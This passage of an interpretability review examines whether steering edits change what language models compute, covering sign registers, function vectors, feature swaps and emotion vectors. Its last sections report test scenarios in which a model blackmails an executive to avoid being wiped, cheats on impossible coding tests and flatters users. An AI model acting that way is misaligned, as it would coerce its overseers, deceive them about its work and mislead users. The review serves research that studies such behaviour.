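The last two rows look the same after "add 3" alone, so the test needs at least two operations. The researcher also has to know what each operation should do to the new value.

### A task with a known rule

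Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built a task with an exact rule. The model receives a starting state and a list of moves, writes down the state after each move, and then reports the final one. There are eight states. In one version they behave like the quaternions, a number system with the units 1, i, j and k, each of which can be positive or negative. A move multiplies the state by i, by j or by one of their inverses. (The model sees arbitrary letters instead of this notation.)

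The order of multiplication affects the sign, since ij = k but ji = −k. The unit depends only on which moves occurred, so the model has to track only the sign step by step.

Start at 1 and multiply by i, which gives i. Then multiply by j on the left, which gives ji = −k. The model writes this state as two tokens, one for the unit and one for the sign. The researchers now edit the activation at the sign token so that it represents "plus", while the text still says "minus". The correct next state depends on both the edit and the next move:

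| Next move | From −k, as written | From k, as edited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply by i | j | −j |
| Multiply by j | −i | i |

An edit that only pushed the model towards "plus" would give the right sign for one of these moves and the wrong sign for the other.

### Editing the sign

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model, to write out the states. They then edited the residual stream in layer 12 at the current sign token:

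$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{\Pi}\,(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{new}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{old}}).$$

The two $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ terms are the average activations for the state with the new sign and with the old one. $\mathbf{\Pi}$ keeps only the part of their difference that lies in a chosen subspace of 16 dimensions, out of 3,584, so the edit is called a rank-16 edit. The value stored in that subspace is called a register.

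The main measure is the share of items on which the next sign matches the one the rule gives for the edited state. It was 0.80 for the quaternions and 0.91 for a second version of the task, based on the symmetries of a square. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or outside the chosen one, scored about 0.02. Ineffective edits score near zero instead of 0.5 because the trained model then continues correctly from the written state, which always gives the opposite sign. Replacing the whole activation worked no better than the rank-16 edit, and one dimension was enough for the quaternions and two for the square.

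Two controls test whether the edit supplies a state or an answer. In one, the researchers kept the edited state but changed the next move. The model's sign matched the actual move more often than the alternative, by 0.57 for the quaternions and 0.68 for the square.

The other control used an edit taken from a single real occurrence of the new state, in a sequence where the next sign differed from the one that the current move should produce. If the edit carried over the source's continuation, the model would write the source's next sign, which is also the sign it would have written without any edit, since there are only two. The model instead wrote the sign that the current move should produce on 80% of items for the quaternions and 90% for the square.

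The results replicated in Mistral-7B, a model from another family, with 0.93 and 0.94 agreement with the edited state. When Qwen wrote its own trace instead of receiving a correct one, agreement was 0.66 for the quaternions and 0.90 for the square, counting only traces that were correct up to the edit. In the square version, later states and final answers also mostly followed the edited state. This is weaker evidence, because once the model has written the changed sign, it can read it from its own text.

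The study also includes a clear case of information that can be decoded but isn't used. The sign could be decoded perfectly at the edited token in both the original Qwen model and a version trained only on final answers, because the sign is written in the token itself. But neither model had learned to apply the rule one step at a time, and agreement after the edit was at chance in both.

### What the register could be

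For the fine-tuned models, this is strong evidence that later computation uses the edited value, but weaker evidence that the value represents the sign rather than the letter written for it. The written trace always uses one letter for "plus" and another for "minus", so the edit may simply make the model treat one letter as the other. The results would be the same whether the model stores the letter or the sign. If the trace could express each sign in several ways, researchers could find the subspace using some of the wordings and test it on the rest.

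Under this rule, reversing the current sign reverses the next sign for every possible move, as the two columns of the table above show. An edit that reversed whatever sign the model was about to write would therefore pass all the tests too. Adding a move that always sets the sign to "plus" would distinguish this edit from one that changes the current sign, because changing the current sign would not affect the sign after that move, while reversing the output would.

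Some evidence about how the edit affects later computation supports a real change of state. For the quaternions, blocking one attention connection in layer 22, from the current sign token to the position where the model predicts the next sign, removed 94% of the effect. Blocking the matching connection from the unit token removed almost none. In the square version, blocking any single connection removed at most 24%, and blocking a fixed set of four removed 69% on average.

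Few variables in ordinary language have an exact rule. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for one by comparing how a model's internal states respond to many operations, chosen only after the state has formed. Two texts may lead to the same answer now but produce states that respond differently when the next request is to compare, invert or combine what the model has read. On tasks about relations, programs and proofs, a single code shared by all operations predicted these responses more economically than a separate code for each. When tested on 16 small networks whose wiring was known, the method identified 14 correctly, but it reported a shared code in one of the 12 networks that had none.

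### Function vectors

Shih and colleagues next asked whether ordinary steering changes a state in the same way. They used function vectors, which are steering vectors for tasks such as translation. According to *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), a small set of attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block, carries information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. To find these heads, researchers record each head's average output on prompts with correct examples. They then insert these averages into runs with scrambled examples and keep the heads that do most to restore the right answer. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs.

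For the quaternion task, Shih and colleagues selected five heads and took the difference between the heads' outputs for the two signs. They multiplied this difference by eight and added it at the same token and layer as the register edit. The model then wrote the intended next sign on 64.3% of held-out examples, compared with 80% for the register edit.

The function-vector edit and the register edit were quite different inside the model. Only 5.7% to 13.4% of the function-vector edit's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace, and the median cosine similarity between the two edits was 0.254. Shih and colleagues conclude that the steering does not work by writing directly into the register.

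These proportions are small partly because the function-vector edit is 2.19 times as long as the register edit. Along the register edit's own direction, it moves the activation by roughly

$$2.19 \times 0.254 \approx 0.56$$

of the full register edit. That is slightly more than half of the way from one sign to the other, which might be enough to reverse the sign on many items. Removing this part of the vector and steering with the rest would be a more direct test.

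### Edits of natural size

A stronger claim is that steering recreates the activation a model would naturally have while doing the task. Shih and colleagues tested this on two tasks, turning present-tense verbs into the past tense with Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish with Llama-3.1-8B. They chose these settings, and the layer and steering strength for each, because steering worked well there.

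Each of the 64 test prompts per model came in two versions. One contained ten correct examples, and the other contained the same examples with the answers shuffled among them. Every edit changed the activation at the last token of the shuffled version.

The scores below measure how much an edit raises the log odds of the right answer over a fixed wrong one. A score of 1 corresponds to the gain from copying in the correct prompt's activation at the chosen layer and every later layer.

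| Edit at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct prompt's activation, one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, shrunk to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, stretched to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
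| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The natural change is the difference between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. Its median length was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The effective function vectors were 77 times as long in Qwen (210.80) and 26 times as long in Llama (20.22).

In these two settings, the natural activation at that layer has almost no effect, so steering does not succeed by recreating it. The direction mattered in Llama, where only the correct task's function vector helped much, but in Qwen another task's vector worked at least as well. The two settings also differ in task, layer and steering strength, so this contrast may not reflect a general difference between Qwen and Llama.

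The natural edits may do so little because they are made too early in the model. Shih and colleagues built the vectors from heads several layers after the edited layer. Those heads have not yet written their outputs to the last token when the model reaches the edited layer, so the natural activation there may contain little information about the task. Repeating the one-layer copy just after those heads would be a fairer comparison.

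Later layers might also convert the oversized edit into a normal task state. To check, the researchers added each vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later layer. If the layers in between had made the conversion, the effect should have remained after the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. This makes an early conversion unlikely but does not exclude a late one, or a task state at another token.

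Another test assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels in the prompt, then reversed the assignment. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment 93.3% of the time and Llama 70.3%. The effect of steering did not reverse with the labels, and part of it stayed with the same literal label. Some of the vector's effect therefore depends on particular output tokens, and the vector does not act as a general signal for "the correct answer".

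### Texas, California and Sacramento

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". It could have identified the state as Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

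The researchers traced connections among the features of a sparse network trained to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks, and the results suggested that the model uses both routes. The two-step route ran through groups of features for Dallas, Texas and saying "Austin", with another group for naming a capital. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely changed those for naming a capital. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened those for naming a capital but barely changed the Texas features. The researchers' method guarantees some of the effects on other features, so they treat changes in the model's answer as more important evidence.

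To swap Texas for California, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state sometimes required activating the new features more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into the computation.

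This meets part of the standard, because changing an intermediate value changed the answer to the capital of the new state. But the researchers tested only the "capital of" operation, so California features that directly promoted "Sacramento" would have produced the same result. Asking for the state's largest city would help distinguish these explanations, since the swap should then change "Houston" to "Los Angeles". The example is also a selected success. Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

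#### Replications

According to a joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, other groups have since reproduced many of the paper's findings in open models. The review warns that these traces describe single prompts, so they can show how a model gets from Dallas to Austin but not how it stores facts in general. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) found features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 similar questions. This supports the claim that the intermediate step exists, but not that later computation uses it.

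Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, swapped features for all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states in Gemma-2-2B. The new state's capital appeared in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for random features matched in number and layer. They could swap features for the city, the state, the capital itself or any combination. They counted the best result for each pair and tried other strengths when the default failed. Some of these successes may therefore come from promoting the answer directly.

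Later studies swap single directions instead of groups of features. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, uses a method called the Jacobian lens to find a direction for each token. On average over many texts, moving an activation along this direction makes the model more likely to produce that token, either at that point in the text or later.

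*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) used these directions in Gemma-3-4B on questions the model already answered correctly. Swapping the state at the city's token made the model answer with the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, and random edits never did. Swapping the country in questions about other parts of the world worked in 98% of cases.

Texas is also readable at the last token of the Dallas question, but the same swap there produced the new state's capital for at most 8% of US pairs. In the Dallas example, it made the model answer "California". The edit at the city token changed the value the model used in later computation, while the edit at the last token mostly changed which word the model output. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model does not use the state at the last token. This is likely but not certain, because in their other experiments the lens's directions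 worked poorly at the last token until the upper layers.

#### Varying the question

The Anthropic paper comes closest to the full test. On 50 two-step questions, swapping the unspoken intermediate concept produced the correct answer for the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also swapped the answers' own directions to check whether the new concept's direction already contained the answer. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the model, which is expected if the model still has to compute the answer from the intermediate concept.

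They then kept the swap fixed and varied the operation. In prompts about France, they replaced the France direction with the China direction and asked about the capital, language and continent, among other things. Across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and number words, the answer was right for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly.

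The prompts in that experiment name France outright. In another experiment, the model had to infer the language from a Spanish passage that never named it. The researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read the question. When asked for a well-known author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It also gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" and the franc, instead of the peseta, as the currency used before the euro. Over eight passages, almost every such answer followed the swap. Several different operations therefore used the edited value correctly.

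Other operations did not use the edited value. When asked to continue the passage, the model kept writing in Spanish. When the passage contained a French sentence, the model still detected the change of language. The word "Spanish" was about as readable in these runs as in the others, so a claim that a model uses a value has to specify which operations use it.

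## Three cases of features presented as abstract

Few studies run all of these tests on a single feature. Anthropic's best-known claims about abstract features date from 2024, 2025 and 2026, and each relies on a different selection of tests.

### The Golden Gate Bridge and errors in code

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues described the features of Claude 3 Sonnet as highly abstract. Their best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Essentially all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, and some weaker ones are on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

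To measure specificity, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activating examples on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations received high ratings, and the ratings fell as activations got weaker. They ran this check on four features chosen for their simple meanings, which they say do not represent the rest of the dictionary.

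Coverage was harder to measure, because an unbiased sample of texts about a concept is difficult to generate. As a basic check, the researchers took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In every example, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also activated on photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text.

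These results rule out a detector for the English words. But each sentence names the bridge, and the Japanese and Greek versions spell out the English name phonetically, so a feature for the name in many scripts would also pass. A description that mentions neither the name nor the city would be a better test. (For a single landmark the distinction matters little, since people seldom discuss the bridge without naming it.)

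The feature for errors in code faced a more demanding test:

| Input | Code-error feature |
| --- | --- |
| A variable misspelled "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme | active |
| "rihgt" in walking directions written in English | inactive |
| A division by zero | active |
| A function told to repeat a message −1 times | active |

The walking directions keep the misspelling but have no code, and the last two inputs have an error but no misspelling. A detector for the misspelling would fail on three of the four rows. The feature might still represent something narrower than "error", such as "an error message comes next", since most of the published examples would make a program fail. The exception is the function that repeats a message −1 times, which would print nothing. More examples of silent bugs, such as a function called "add" that subtracts, would help distinguish the two descriptions.

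Steering changed the output in ways that fit the label. Setting the feature to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for correct code. At minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug. After a small change to the prompt, the same negative steering made the model rewrite the code correctly, which is hard to explain if the feature only predicts error messages. Templeton and colleagues note that this last result is sensitive to prompt details.

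Another feature tracks addition. It activates on the function name "bar" when the code defines "bar" to add two numbers, but not when it defines "bar" to multiply them. It also activates when "bar" calls another function that adds. The name is the same in each case, so the feature must depend on what the function does. With the feature set to five times its maximum activation, the model gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The feature was also among the ten with the largest estimated contribution when the model worked out the result of code that did add.

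These two code features have better evidence than most, because the researchers kept a word fixed and changed what it meant. The steering evidence is weaker, since the researchers set features to three to ten times their maximum activation. At ten times its maximum, the bridge feature made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, but a feature that represented only the name might have the same effect. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to check whether their features capture the model's computations faithfully.

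### Features shared across languages

Translation is a hard test for a word detector because it changes nearly every token while keeping the meaning. An English paraphrase often keeps names, common words and word stems. A detector for "wait" should stay inactive on the French "attendez", while a feature for rethinking should activate on French text in which the speaker has just noticed a mistake.

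Passing the test shows coverage but not specificity. A feature that responds to "wait", "attendez" and "espera" may only detect translations of the same word, in which case it would also respond to a French sentence about waiting for a bus. A bilingual version of the four-text test would need both sentences in both languages.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers found features for smallness and for opposites that were shared across the languages, and other features that produced the answer in the right language. When they suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. Because the correct synonym is a different word in each language, a feature that simply promoted one answer word could not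 produce this result.

The study also measured sharing over whole paragraphs. If $A$ is the set of features that activate anywhere in a paragraph and $B$ is the set that activate anywhere in its translation, the overlap is

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The researchers compared the feature overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Overlap between translations was highest in the model's middle layers and low at its beginning and end, where features handle the words of a particular language.

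Suppose 300 features activate on an English paragraph, 300 on its French translation and 150 on both. The overlap is 150/450, or 33%. If 60 of the shared features respond to commas, full stops or the beginning of a text, two unrelated paragraphs would share those 60 as well, for an overlap of 60/540, or 11%. Comparing the 33% with this 11% baseline therefore accounts for punctuation and position.

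The baseline of unrelated paragraphs doesn't account for names and numbers. "Marie Curie" and "1903" appear unchanged in both the English and the French paragraph but probably not in an unrelated one. If 30 of the shared features respond to such strings, the gap between 33% and 11% overstates how many features reflect shared meaning. Pairs such as English and Chinese reduce this problem because most names change script, although digits may not. A stricter baseline would use unrelated paragraphs that contain the same names and numbers.

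The measure also counts a feature that activates on one token the same as a feature that activates throughout the text. It covers a whole dictionary, so a researcher cannot tell from a high overlap whether a particular feature, such as one labelled "deception", still activates when the text is translated.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, make the most ambitious of these claims. They found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion concepts, including "calm", "desperate" and "blissful". They argue that each direction represents the broad concept of an emotion and influences what the model does, but they do not claim that the model feels anything.

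#### Building the vectors

The researchers derived these directions from stories written by Claude, not from an SAE. Claude wrote 12 short stories for each combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions, about 205,000 in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms so that the stories would convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances.

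They then ran the model on the stories and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards. If $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_e$ is the average for emotion $e$ and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average over all the emotions, the raw vector is

$$\mathbf{v}_e = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_e - \bar{\mathbf{x}}.$$

Since every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, the subtraction removes most of what comes from the topic. But the vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers collected activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions $\mathbf{u}_k$ along which those activations vary, using enough of them to account for half the variance. They removed these directions from each vector:

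$$\mathbf{v}'_e = \mathbf{v}_e - \sum_k (\mathbf{u}_k\cdot\mathbf{v}_e)\,\mathbf{u}_k.$$

This cleaning removes variation that also occurs in neutral text, such as differences in format. It can't remove confounds that come with the emotion, such as stock phrases, and the published stories contain many of these. In two of the five sample stories for "nervous", someone wipes sweaty palms on their jeans, and in two of the five for "surprised", someone's jaw goes slack. The ban on synonyms also didn't fully work, since one "happy" story describes a laugh as "surprised and delighted".

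#### How far word associations go

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tests whether the ban on emotion words rules out an explanation based on vocabulary. It represents each story by the average of its words' static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. The average ignores word order, and "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit".

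The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used a set that another researcher had generated with the same instructions and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model often broke the rule against naming an emotion, and the set's creator discarded 493 of the 1,300 texts, almost all for this reason. The remaining texts included 709 stories about 12 emotions. Barenholtz built emotion directions from stories on some topics and tested them on 188 stories on other topics.

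| Direction built from | AUROC | Correct emotion out of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word vectors averaged over stories | 0.84 to 0.88 | 41% to 51% |
| The vector for the emotion word alone | 0.75 to 0.80 | 28% to 33% |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 8% |

The ranges cover three sets of word vectors. The second row uses no stories, so the association between "nervous" and words like "sweaty" is enough alone to identify many of the stories. In a separate set of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01.

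Banning a word therefore does little to remove the vocabulary that goes with it, which is also a problem for baselines that count keywords. Barenholtz ran a similar test on a reported "pain" direction in 25 language models. Keyword counts had reached an AUROC of 0.73, which an earlier review took as evidence that the direction was not lexical. Averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. But the word vectors only weakly separated pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), while the language models' directions separated the two in every case.

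The emotion results cover 12 emotions rather than 171, and Barenholtz did not test a language model's vectors on the same stories, so the size of Claude's advantage is unknown. He also says that his method cannot address the steering results.

Surface lexical cues could explain some of the evidence that the emotion vectors are abstract. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one about a daughter's first steps. Just before the model's reply, the vector for the suggested emotion was generally the most active. However, the "desperate" prompt mentions lost savings and an eviction notice, and "bankrupt" is among the five tokens that the "desperate" vector promotes most. The vectors' overall arrangement, in which the main axis runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, is also weak evidence, because Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a simple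 embedding model might reproduce it.

#### The same words with a different meaning

The dose test is much harder to pass with word associations because the user's message is a fixed sentence about taking Tylenol, a common painkiller, for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changes. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, the "afraid" vector responds increasingly strongly as the dose becomes dangerous, while the "calm" vector's response falls.

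A cheerful version of the message makes the test stricter. The user feels "really great", reports that all the pain is gone and asks for help getting more Tylenol. The dose is either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. At the digit, early layers showed no clear difference between the two doses. In later layers the "terrified" vector was higher for the dangerous dose, with the largest difference just before the reply. A detector for frightening words would find none in this message, and a detector for large numbers should probably have responded at the digit.

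Negation gives a similar result. Whether a user mentions feeling an emotion or not feeling it, the matching vector responds to the emotion word in early layers. By the late layers, the response to the negated version has dropped to nearly zero. The vector is therefore accurately described as a word detector in early layers and a concept detector in late layers, so a claim about an emotion vector should specify the layer. Most of the study uses a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

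The vectors track whichever emotion matters for the words the model is reading or about to write, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or someone in a story, rather than following one character's mood through a text. The researchers also tried to find a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which speakers hide their emotions or talk about something else. It identified the emotion correctly in 39% to 83% of held-out cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most strongly had little emotional content, so the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training data, a problem the held-out test had not revealed.

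#### The preference experiment

To test whether the vectors influence choices, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, from gaining someone's trust to defrauding elderly people. The model chose between the two activities in each of 4,032 ordered pairs. The researchers used these choices to calculate an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity. A higher score means the model chose that activity more often.

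They then measured how strongly each emotion vector responded to the words of each activity. Across the activities, the "blissful" vector's response correlated with the Elo score at 0.71, and the "hostile" vector's at −0.74. The wording of the activities may explain part of these correlations. "Work on something you find genuinely boring" scored 0.023 on "blissful", about the same as "be genuinely thanked for something you helped with" (0.022).

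In the causal test, the researchers steered half of the activities by adding an emotion vector to the model's activations while it read them, and left the other half unchanged. The "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77% of them with "blissful" steering and about 15% with "hostile" steering.

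They repeated this with 35 vectors. The more strongly a vector's natural response correlated with preference, the more steering with it changed the scores, and the correlation between the two was 0.85. In the base model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant, it was 0.87. This is better evidence than a single successful steering run, because the natural responses predicted both the direction and the relative size of 35 effects.

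It is less clear whether the model's preferences depend on 35 separate emotions. The more pleasant a language model rated an emotion, the more positively that emotion's vector tended to correlate with preference (a correlation of 0.76). As with the red and scarlet targets, the broader description, "pleasant", may fit the cause better than "blissful".

The pushes were also large. Sofroniew and colleagues express steering strength as a fraction of the activations' average length, and they used 0.5 in the preference experiment. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation, one such push turns the activation by about 27 degrees, and they applied it across several middle layers. When they asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people, steering with "blissful" at 0.3 made it call the activity "delightful and heartwarming". At 0.5, the model no longer mentioned fraud and instead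 described making someone's day brighter. So in the preference experiment, the model may sometimes have chosen a steered activity because it had lost track of what the activity was.

#### Blackmail and cheating

The experiments on misaligned behaviour used smaller pushes. In one, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be wiped. It learns that the executive in charge is having an affair, and could blackmail him to prevent the wipe. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the released version recognized the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone.

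In another experiment, the model has to write code that passes impossible tests. It can admit failure, or it can cheat by writing code that passes the tests without doing what the task intended. The table shows results for one blackmail scenario and one coding task at a steering strength of 0.05.

| Behaviour and vector | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackmail, "desperate" | 0% | 22% | 72% |
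| Blackmail, "calm" | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Cheating, "desperate" | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating, "calm" | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Across all seven coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the "desperate" strength increased from −0.1 to +0.1. It fell from about 65% to about 10% as the "calm" strength increased over the same range.

Vectors for other emotions served as controls. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone can't explain these results, though it might explain the preferences. "Angry" raised blackmail at low strength, but the rate fell at high strength because the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead. Reducing "nervous" made blackmail more common, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations.

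In a test of flattery, steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model agree more with users' false beliefs, and steering away from these emotions made it harsher. Steering towards "calm" reduced blackmail but increased flattery, so the "calm" vector is not simply a direction for good behaviour.

Neither the paper nor its appendix describes a control that steers with random directions of the same length, which is the most obvious gap. Random disruption is still an unlikely explanation for the results, because damage to the activations might raise or lower the blackmail rate but would not be expected to cut it to zero when steering one way and triple it when steering the other. The control would matter most for the vectors with smaller effects.

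#### Other explanations for the steering results

Large steering strengths are less of a concern in the blackmail experiment than in the preference experiment because the edits were much closer to natural size, although the researchers steered throughout the evaluation. Across prompts that included emotionally charged ones, the average cosine similarity between the released model's activations and the 171 vectors ranged from about −0.04 to 0.05. A single push at a strength of 0.05 changes that similarity by about 0.05, roughly the difference between no response and the strongest average response. A push at 0.5 changes it by about 0.45.

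Another possibility is that the vectors change the model's behavior by promoting emotion words. The "desperate" vector promotes "desperate" and "urgent", and writing about its desperate situation may lead the model to blackmail. However, in one steered coding transcript, the model cheated without any visible sign of emotion.

Emotion deflection vectors, as the researchers call them, are a better control. They built these from dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion, such as one where an employee stays outwardly calm after losing a promotion. For negative emotions, these vectors also promote words for the hidden emotion, but steering with them had little or no effect on blackmail. Promoting emotion words is therefore probably not enough to cause blackmail. A more direct test would be to prevent the model from writing out its reasoning and measure the blackmail rate again.

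The vectors might also carry the content of the stories used to build them, but when the researchers steered strongly and asked the model what had just happened, it did not invent events from the stories. They also built a second set of vectors from dialogues. The two sets agreed reasonably well on the 12 prompts with unnamed emotions (average $R^2$ of 0.66), but much less for "calm" and "loving". "Calm" is one of the two vectors behind the main results, and its meaning seems to depend more than most on the texts used to build it. Repeating the blackmail experiment with the dialogue version of "calm" would show whether the effect depends on the stories.

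Subtracting a fixed amount of the "desperate" vector also differs from removing the amount present, since it can push the activation well below its normal range. An interchange intervention would avoid this problem. A researcher could write a second version of the blackmail scenario in which the wipe is a month away instead of seven minutes, then copy only the component along the "desperate" vector from the urgent version into the relaxed one, at matching tokens. If blackmail became more common, and copying components along random directions did not have this effect, this would be strong evidence that the model uses the vector at the values it reaches without steering.
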